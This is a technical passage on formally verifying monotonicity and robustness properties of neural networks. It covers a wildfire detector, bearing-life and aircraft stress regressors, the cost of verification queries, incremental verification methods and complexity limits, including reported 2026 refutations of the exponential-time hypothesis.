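where t is zero throughout the earlier image. The original target has s = 1, and s = 2 makes it twice as intense. As s varies, the input moves along a straight line in a space of 1,250 dimensions.

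This formula is a weighted sum plus a constant, which is what an ordinary network layer computes, so the encoding needs no new kind of property.

1. Build a layer with one input, s. Its weights are the target's pixel values, and its constants are the background's.
2. Place this layer before the detector f. The combined network f(L(s)) has one input and one output.
3. Run the combined network at s = 1 and record the score.
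4. Ask the verifier to prove that the score is at least this high for every s from 1 to 2.

A small example shows why the extra layer is better than giving each pixel its own range. Suppose an image has only two pixels, a center c and a neighbour n, with background values 0.2 and 0.3 and target values 0.4 and 0.1. The detector detects bright spots that stand out from their surroundings, so its score is ReLU(3c − 2n). Doubling the target's intensity raises c from 0.6 to 1 and n from 0.4 to 0.5, so the score rises from 1 to 2.

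If c and n could vary independently within these ranges, the verifier would also have to check c = 0.6 with n = 0.5, where the score is only 0.8. It would report a violation for an image that no scaling of this target produces. With the extra layer, the verifier can substitute c = 0.2 + 0.4s and n = 0.3 + 0.1s, and the score simplifies to ReLU(s), which is increasing. A useful detector's score may well fall when some individual pixel values rise, so the detector should not be required to be monotone in every pixel.

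The same encoding works for any change that follows a straight line through the input space. *DeepCert* (2021) models haze by mixing each pixel with a fixed haze colour, and increasing the share of that colour moves the image along a straight line. For a bearing, an engineer could use the extra layer to raise vibration and temperature together, in the proportions that real damage produces.

### A comparison with one reference score

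The condition that the verifier checks is

> f(L(s)) ≥ f(L(1)) for every s from 1 to 2.

Refaeli and colleagues first state the rule for every pair of intensities, then replace it with this comparison to the original target, which is weaker than monotonicity along the line. Suppose the score is 0.6 at s = 1, rises to 0.9 at s = 1.4 and falls to 0.7 at s = 2. The network satisfies the weaker condition even though the score falls between s = 1.4 and s = 2.

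The alert threshold determines whether such a drop matters. If the threshold is 0.5, the system detects the original fire, and the proof guarantees that it also detects every stronger version up to s = 2. If the threshold is 0.8, the system misses the original fire, detects it at s = 1.4 and misses it again at s = 2. The condition therefore protects only detections already made at s = 1, and a fire first detected at a higher intensity can be missed again as it intensifies.

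More reference points would bring the guarantee closer to full monotonicity. An engineer could record the scores at 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, and prove that on each of the four intervals the score stays between the values at the two ends. The scores for any two intensities in different intervals would then be in the right order, because a recorded score lies between them. Only intensities within the same interval, at most 0.25 apart, could still have scores in the wrong order.

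*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduces ExactLine, which could check every pair exactly because it finds all the linear pieces of a network along a given line. It follows the line through one layer at a time and marks each point where a ReLU switches on or off. For max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, it marks the points where a different value becomes the largest. The network is linear between neighbouring marks, so it is monotonic along the whole line exactly when the scores at successive marks never decrease. In the example above, the marks at 1, 1.4 and 2 would have scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, so the check would find both the violation and its size.

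ExactLine supports all the layer types that Refaeli and colleagues list for the detector. They do not name its activation functions, but if these are ReLUs, the network has about 39,600 of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. They do not test monotonicity, but they suggest using ExactLine to look for counterexamples before running a slower verifier.

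### Verdicts and times

Refaeli and colleagues checked 2,011 background-target pairs with α,β-CROWN, using one query per pair. The table also includes their second property, which concerns blur.

| | Monotonicity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Free inputs | 1 | 4 |
| Hardware per query | one processor core or CPU | one graphics processor |
| Valid | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Invalid | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
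| Unknown (timeout) | 0 | 1,251 (62%) |
| Average time for a proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 s | 44 s |

Every monotonicity query finished within five minutes, even though the condition, like the local bearing-life properties, has no slack at its reference point. With one free input, branch and bound can cut the line into short intervals. Once the interval next to s = 1 is so short that no unit switches on or off inside it, the bound on that interval is exact.

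The times are probably a poor measure of how hard individual queries were. Finding counterexamples took almost as long as finding proofs, although running the network at a few hundred intensities should reveal most violations much sooner. Much of the time may have gone into work that every query required, such as computing bounds for a large network without a graphics processor.

The 877 counterexamples are harder to interpret than the proofs because Refaeli and colleagues do not report how far the score fell or whether any fall crossed the alert threshold. Some violations could be rounding errors close to s = 1. The largest fall for each pair would show how many of the 877 matter in practice.

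Elbit's engineers examine the counterexamples for background textures or target shapes that cause failures, then add similar images to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining can be worthwhile even for small violations, but it changes the weights, so the 1,134 proofs do not apply to the new network.

### Four free inputs for blur

A distant fire in its early stages is smaller than one pixel, and the camera's optics spread its heat signal over an area of about 5 × 5 pixels. The pattern depends on where the fire lies within the central pixel and on small manufacturing differences between sensors. The blur property requires the score to stay at or above the alert threshold for every combination of horizontal position, vertical position, blur width and intensity. Both positions range over the full width of a pixel, and the ranges for blur width and intensity are confidential.

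The sensor manufacturer's function for computing the blur contains operations that verifiers do not support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to approximate it. This network turns the four quantities into a 5 × 5 patch, a fixed layer adds the patch to the background, and the detector scores the result. The small network's errors on validation data were below the sensor's noise level. But a proof about the combined network applies to the manufacturer's function only if the small network is also accurate between the validation points, and verifying this remains future work.

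Sixty-two percent of the blur queries timed out after four hours on a graphics processor. Refaeli and colleagues report an overall average of 2,188 seconds, which is misleading because it is consistent with their other figures only if each timeout counts as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as the full four hours gives an average of about 3.1 hours. The paper's figures for the number of queries are also inconsistent, since the set-up mentions 1,698 backgrounds but the verdicts add up to 2,011.

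The number of free inputs explains much of the difference. Cutting one range into 100 parts gives 100 cases, while cutting four ranges in the same way gives 100 million. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes this exponential growth as the reason why many newer tools split on ReLUs instead. But the number of linear pieces can grow just as quickly. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give a limit of the order of

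> n^(h·d)

pieces for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units each. With 100 units in each of three hidden layers, this is about a million for one input and 10²⁴ for four.

These are worst-case figures, but experiments show the same trend. Fukuda and colleagues took 45 global-robustness problems and varied the share of inputs that could differ between the two runs.

| Share of inputs that may differ | Problems solved by SABRE | Average number of undecided ReLUs |
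|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 41 of 45 | 17 |
| 25% | 40 of 45 | 36 |
| 50% | 35 of 45 | 83 |
| 100% | 24 of 45 | 406 |

The networks in the last column have 2,068 ReLUs. Doubling the share of inputs from 50% to 100% multiplied the number of undecided ReLUs by almost five, because each additional input can widen the range of values that reach a ReLU.

The width of the input ranges has a similar effect. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that lower bounds become tighter as the input range shrinks around the network's minimum. Doubling the intensity in the monotonicity queries scales every target pixel by the same factor, whereas moving the fire across a whole pixel in the blur queries changes the pattern by shifting much of the fire's signal from one pixel to another.

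However, four free inputs alone do not make a problem intractable. In the same 2019 experiments, a method that split on inputs solved 98% of 188 queries about the five-input ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks within an hour each. It did much worse on image classifiers with 784 free inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 ReLUs, whereas the wildfire detector's layer sizes imply that a 5 × 5 patch can affect about 6,000 of its units.

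Properties that hold by a small margin also take longer to prove, as the 2019 experiments found. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr et al., 2026) uses both the margin and the number of active inputs to control the difficulty of some of its test problems. The monotonicity queries have no margin at s = 1, while a blur query has one whenever the lowest score is above the threshold. Judged by margin alone, many blur queries should have been easier, so the extra inputs and wider variation must have outweighed that advantage.

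The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the inputs, because the blur queries also include the imitation network and check a different output condition. A fairer test would keep the blur network and condition, and let one of the four quantities vary at a time. If position and blur width are fixed, the manufacturer's function gives a single pattern, and intensity only scales it. The query then covers one line of inputs and doesn't need the imitation network. An engineer could check many such lines for different positions and blur widths, but the proofs would not cover the values between them.

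### Other backgrounds, other targets and noise

Each monotonicity proof covers one background, one target and intensities from 1 to 2. Refaeli and colleagues' formal definition has no upper limit on intensity, so a valid verdict does not cover a fire that becomes three times as intense. It also does not cover fires weaker than the original target, which are the hardest to detect.

The proofs do not extend to other backgrounds, even similar ones. At best, the 2,011 pairs are a sample for estimating how often the condition holds. If they were independent random draws from operating conditions, the true share would probably lie between 54% and 59%. But images from the same flight are likely to resemble each other, which makes the estimate less certain. The crew also could not use the estimate to determine whether the condition holds for the image in front of them.

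A real fire may also change shape as it intensifies. Scaling a fixed pattern is reasonable while the fire is much smaller than a pixel, because the optics determine its shape in the image. Once the fire spreads over several pixels, its pattern changes and the input is no longer on the line. Aircraft movement or a difference in sensor noise between two images also moves the input off the line. The proof does not cover such inputs, even when the only difference is a tiny change to one background pixel.

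Engineers could allow for noise by adding a few free inputs to the extra layer, each changing one pixel or a group of pixels by a small amount. The verifier would then check a thin region around the line. The blur results suggest that each added input could make the query much harder, so it would make sense to start with the few directions in which real images vary most.

The first network also needs separate evidence. If it does not select the region that contains the fire, the second network never receives the image, and a proof about the second network's score cannot prevent the missed alert.

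## How cost grows with the number of properties

Each proof about the wildfire detector covers one background and one target, so Refaeli and colleagues needed 2,011 queries to check a single rule. Local properties multiply in the same way for other regressors. An engineer who checks each indicator of a bearing separately needs

> number of queries = test points × indicators × shift sizes.

Checking every combination of 1,000 test windows, 20 indicators and four shifts (5%, 10%, 15% and 20%) takes 80,000 queries. α,β-CROWN typically proved a bearing-life property in about a second, so 80,000 proofs would take about 22 hours. But starting the tool took another 5.6 seconds, so a script that restarts it for every query would run for more than six days.

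Covering the whole input domain takes far more queries. If an engineer divides the range of each of d inputs into k parts, the grid has

> kᵈ cells,

and each cell needs at least one query. In the bearing example, one more test window adds 80 queries, whereas one more input multiplies the size of the grid by k. Refining only the mixed cells, as Vidot does, avoids most of a fine grid.

### The weight of timeouts

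If the queries share no work, the total time is the sum of the individual times, so twice as many similar queries take twice as long. Running them on several machines shortens the wait but not the total computing time, and the wait is at least as long as the longest query.

A few slow queries can account for most of the sum. Suppose a share q of the N queries runs until the time limit T, and the others take t seconds on average. The total is

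> N·((1 − q)·t + q·T).

If decided queries take 2 seconds on average and the time limit is 300 seconds, a 1% timeout rate adds 3 seconds to the average time per query, more than all the decided queries combined. In the wildfire detector's blur test, 62% of queries timed out after four hours, using about 80% of the computing time. Doubling the limit could have added another 5,000 hours without deciding any more queries.

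### A quick step before a slow one

A quick method can reduce the number of queries that reach a slow one. If the quick step takes t₁ seconds per query and decides a share p of them, and the slow step takes t₂ seconds for each of the rest, the total is

> N·t₁ + (1 − p)·N·t₂.

Running the slow step on everything takes N·t₂, so the quick step saves time when t₁ < p·t₂.

In an invented example with 1,000 properties, the quick step takes 2 seconds per property and decides 80% of them, and the slow step takes 60 seconds for each of the remaining 200. Together they take 2,000 + 12,000 = 14,000 seconds, or just under four hours. The slow step alone would take 60,000 seconds, or almost 17 hours. With these times, the quick step would save time if it decided more than one property in 30.

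This comparison assumes that the slow step takes 60 seconds for every query, but the queries a quick method decides are often easy for the slow one too. If the slow step takes only e seconds for those, the condition becomes t₁ < p·e. With e = 5, the slow step alone would take 16,000 seconds in total, and the saving shrinks from 77% to 12.5%.

### Stress prediction at Airbus

Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) timed such steps separately and together in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*. Their networks predict 81 stress values in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads, so that an airline can plan maintenance for each aircraft. The property is stability, which requires that when every load may vary by up to 5%, each predicted stress changes by at most 5%, or by at most 1 if its size is no more than 10.

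The first step uses projected gradient descent to search for a violation. The second uses CROWN to compute linear bounds without splitting, and the third solves an exact MILP. The table shows the total time for 1,000 test points on two networks.

| Steps | Trained for 2 epochs | Trained for 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| MILP alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |
| Search, then MILP | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Linear bounds, then MILP | 267 s | 827 s |
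| Search, linear bounds, then MILP | 16.6 s | 320 s |

Every combination decided all 1,000 points, and the three steps together were 16 times as fast as the MILP on one network and 3.4 times as fast on the other.

On the second network, the search refuted 448 points and the linear bounds proved 529 of the rest, which left 23 for the MILP. Those 23 took 307 of the 320 seconds, or about 13 seconds each, although the MILP averaged 1.1 seconds per point when it handled all 1,000. With that average, the formula would have predicted a total of 39 seconds. A trial run can also underestimate the total, because a random sample of 50 points has a 31% chance of containing none of the 23.

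Linear bounds alone saved no time on the first network. The MILP tool computes simpler bounds of its own before it calls the solver, and these were enough to prove all but four of the true properties. The tool spent most of its time on the 442 false properties. Bounds cannot refute these, but the search identified them in 10.7 seconds.

The same steps work for monotonicity, with a different output condition, but linear bounds would probably prove a smaller share of the properties because local monotonicity leaves no slack at the test point.

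### Which step should come first

A search and a sound bounding method never decide the same query, so their order affects only the time. Suppose the search takes a seconds per query and refutes a share r, while bounding takes b seconds and proves a share v. Searching first costs a + (1 − r)·b per query, and bounding first costs b + (1 − v)·a. Searching first is therefore faster when

> r/a > v/b.

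The step that decides more queries per second should run first. On the first Airbus network, the search decided 41 points per second and the linear bounds decided 168. Running the bounds first would have cut the time for these two steps from about 12.7 seconds to 8, if the search takes equally long on every point. On the second network, it would have saved about 5 of the 320 seconds, because the MILP takes most of the time. Ducoffe and colleagues mention this order as an alternative but do not time it.

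The best order also depends on how many properties are true. In the bearing-life benchmark, 46 of the 62 properties were false in 2022 and only 17 in 2026. If searching refuted every false property and bounding proved every true one, searching first would have been faster in 2022 if a search took less than 2.9 times as long as bounding, and in 2026 if it took less than 0.38 times as long.

If an engineer will reject the network after any violation, the first counterexample ends the check, so it makes sense to search for counterexamples on every query before trying to prove any property. With 17 of 62 properties false, a search that never missed a violation would need three or four queries on average to find the first.

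### Verdicts that follow from other verdicts

Some queries need no computation because their answers follow from earlier results. If a monotonicity property holds for shifts of up to 20% from a test window, it also holds for shifts of up to 5%, because the narrower range lies inside the wider one. For the same reason, a counterexample within 5% refutes the property for 20%.

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used this relation to cut verifier calls by nearly 60% in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. They call the relation monotonicity, but it describes how the verdict changes with the size of the range, not how the network's output changes with its input. Their network, an Airbus prototype with about 8,000 ReLUs, sorts images taken from a taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. They checked whether its classification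 stays the same when noise changes each pixel separately and when a brightness change shifts all pixels equally.

The method works for any two ranges that can grow independently. In the following invented example, a bearing's vibration and temperature may each rise by up to the amount shown, and the predicted life must not exceed its value at the test window. Verdicts marked "checked" require a verifier call.

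| Temperature rise | Vibration up to 5% | Up to 10% | Up to 15% | Up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | valid, checked | invalid, checked | invalid | invalid |
| Up to 15% | valid | valid, checked | invalid, checked | invalid |
| Up to 10% | valid | valid | valid, checked | invalid, checked |
| Up to 5% | valid | valid | valid | valid, checked |

The search starts in the top left corner. If a cell is valid, every cell below it is also valid, and the search moves one column to the right. If it is invalid, every cell to its right is also invalid, and the search moves down one row. Each call thus finishes a row or a column, so a grid with m values on each side needs at most 2m − 1 calls instead of m². Here that is 7 instead of 16.

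Elboher and colleagues checked every combination of five noise levels and six brightness levels for each image. They needed 13,231 calls for 1,097 images, about 12 per image, and deduced the other 59% of the verdicts. They varied contrast alone, over nine levels, and used bisection, which starts with the middle level and halves the remaining possibilities with each verdict. This took 3,915 calls for 1,145 images, 62% fewer than checking every level.

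The search may reduce running time by less than it reduces the number of verifier calls. It follows the border between valid and invalid, where a property holds or fails by a small margin, and skips many narrow ranges that a verifier could settle quickly. Elboher and colleagues do not report how long the skipped queries would have taken. In the times they do report, proofs about brightness alone took 70 to 84 seconds on average, while allowing the lowest nonzero level of noise raised the average to between 315 and 1,111 seconds.

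A timeout also prevents the method from deducing results for neighbouring cells. The method then has to search the rest of that column separately, and the bound of 2m − 1 calls no longer applies. Another 48 images did not finish within the limit of 80 hours per image, for a total of 3,840 hours if each used its full allowance.

For the four shift sizes in the bearing example, starting with the widest range may be better than bisecting. If the property is valid at 20%, one query settles all four sizes. Otherwise, two more queries find the widest valid shift. When more than half of the properties hold at 20%, this approach averages fewer than two queries per property, whereas bisection always needs at least two. But the widest range is also the most likely to time out, and a query on a narrower range might still succeed.

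A similar saving is possible across indicators. A query that lets ten indicators rise independently covers the ten queries that each raise one. If the joint query is valid, it replaces all ten; otherwise, the engineer may still have to run them. The joint query reduces the average number of calls if it is valid more than one time in ten, but it is harder to solve because more inputs can vary.

With the slope form, one proof for a box covers every local property whose input range lies inside that box, even if the properties belong to different test points. A query that compares outputs with f(x) cannot share a proof across test points in this way, because each point has its own reference value.

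### Reusing part of the search

Even when a wider query does not settle a narrower one, the verifier may be able to reuse some of the work. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store conflicts, which are combinations of unit states that the verifier has ruled out during branch and bound because no input in the range both produces them and violates the property. A conflict found for one range also holds for every smaller range inside it, as long as the output condition is the same or stricter.

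For the function f from the first section, a verifier that has analyzed inputs from −1 to 2 has shown that the first unit cannot be off while the second is on. It stores this combination as a conflict and does not need to examine it again for inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. At each split, a separate logic solver checks the stored conflicts and can also deduce the states of further units.

Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on two tasks relevant here. The first was to find the largest safe disturbance for each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185. The second task used 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system and split the input range of any query that timed out. The smaller queries inherited conflicts from the query that had timed out,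 and the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

Conflicts found on one range can be reused only on narrower ranges it contains, which is another reason to start with the widest shift. They generally cannot be reused across test windows, because neither window's range necessarily contains the other's.

After retraining, every property needs a new proof, even if the weights have barely changed. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the search tree from verifying the old network, which records the units the verifier split and in what order. IVAN removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds on the old network and starts the new proof from the remaining ones. It recomputes all bounds with the new weights, so an outdated tree can slow verification but cannot produce a false proof.

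In Ugare and colleagues' small example, verifying the updated network takes nine bounding calls from scratch and three with IVAN. Across their experiments, IVAN sped up verification by an average of 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The original and updated networks must have the same architecture. The speedup also depends on how similar they are, so it should be greatest after small changes, such as storing the weights with fewer digits.

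### When more queries take less time

Splitting one query into many can reduce the total time if each part is much simpler. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) reports an extreme case in a model that is not a neural network. The model uses four inputs to predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, and its score must not fall as the shaking gets stronger. Each of its 100 decision trees compares inputs with thresholds and returns a number, and the score is the sum of these numbers.

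The direct query joins two copies of the whole model, as it would for a neural network, and took 480 seconds to prove. Kumar then checked each tree separately, and all 100 queries together took 0.6 seconds, about 800 times less. The separate proofs are enough because a sum of non-decreasing functions is also non-decreasing.

A failed part does not refute the whole model, because one tree may fall while the others rise enough to compensate. Splitting the query worked because training had forced every tree to respond in the required direction. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3% under this restriction, which also covered groundwater depth and distance from the nearest bank or slope. The solver found a violation in the unrestricted model within a second, so that query did not need to be split.

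An ordinary ReLU network rarely allows such a division. The output of a network with one hidden layer is also a sum, with one term per unit, but f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is monotonic even though its second term decreases. Checking the terms separately would fail on f and on any other network whose monotonicity depends on one unit offsetting another. The method suits networks that add up separate subnetworks, each monotonic by itself.

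### The worst case for one query

All these methods reduce the number of queries or the work they repeat, but none limits the time that a single query can take. Wurm's construction showed that checking monotonicity in one input is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. An earlier proof by Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, covers a broader kind of rule:

> if Ax ≤ Ay, then f(x) ≤ f(y).

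A is a table of weights that turns the inputs into one or more weighted sums. Each sum for x must be at or below the same sum for y. The rule for deteriorating brakes has this form, and its sums count the brakes on each side that are in a given mode or worse. Pairs of sums with opposite signs can force the remaining inputs to be equal.

For a ReLU network, a list of which units are on and off in each copy of the network can serve as evidence of a violation. Given the right list, a linear program can quickly find a violating pair of inputs, but finding that list is difficult.

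Networks with sigmoid units, whose response is a smooth S-shaped curve, have no linear pieces to list. Wurm shows that verifying monotonicity for them is ∀ℝ-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement built from additions, multiplications and comparisons is true for all real numbers. The class ∀ℝ includes every co-NP problem and may include harder ones. Verifiers can still prove many properties of sigmoid networks with sound bounds, but they may have to give up completeness.

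Co-NP-completeness does not prove that any query needs exponential time, because a fast algorithm for all of them would exist if P equals NP, which is still unknown. To obtain stronger limits, researchers often assume the exponential-time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses has a solution. The hypothesis states that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(c·n) steps in the worst case for a formula with n variables. Wurm's reduction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 4n + 2m + 3 units. If the hypothesis holds, some monotonicity queries therefore need time exponential in the size of the network.

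OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, the new algorithm's running time is mainly a power of 2 whose exponent is of the order of

> n·log log n / √(log n),

which grows more slowly than n. A second algorithm, in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also refutes the hypothesis. Both refutations have machine-checked proofs.

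Limits on verification that depended on the hypothesis are now unproven. Froese and colleagues assumed it when they studied how long it takes to decide whether a ReLU network with h hidden layers and d inputs ever has a positive output. They concluded that the running time must include the problem's size raised to an exponent that grows at least in proportion to (h + d)². This limit may still be true, and the loss of its proof does not mean that anyone has a faster verifier.

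OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) does not directly speed up monotonicity checks. Wurm's reduction turns formulas into networks, but a verifier would need to turn networks into formulas, and the variables this adds could cancel the gain. The new algorithm is also impractical for formulas. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.
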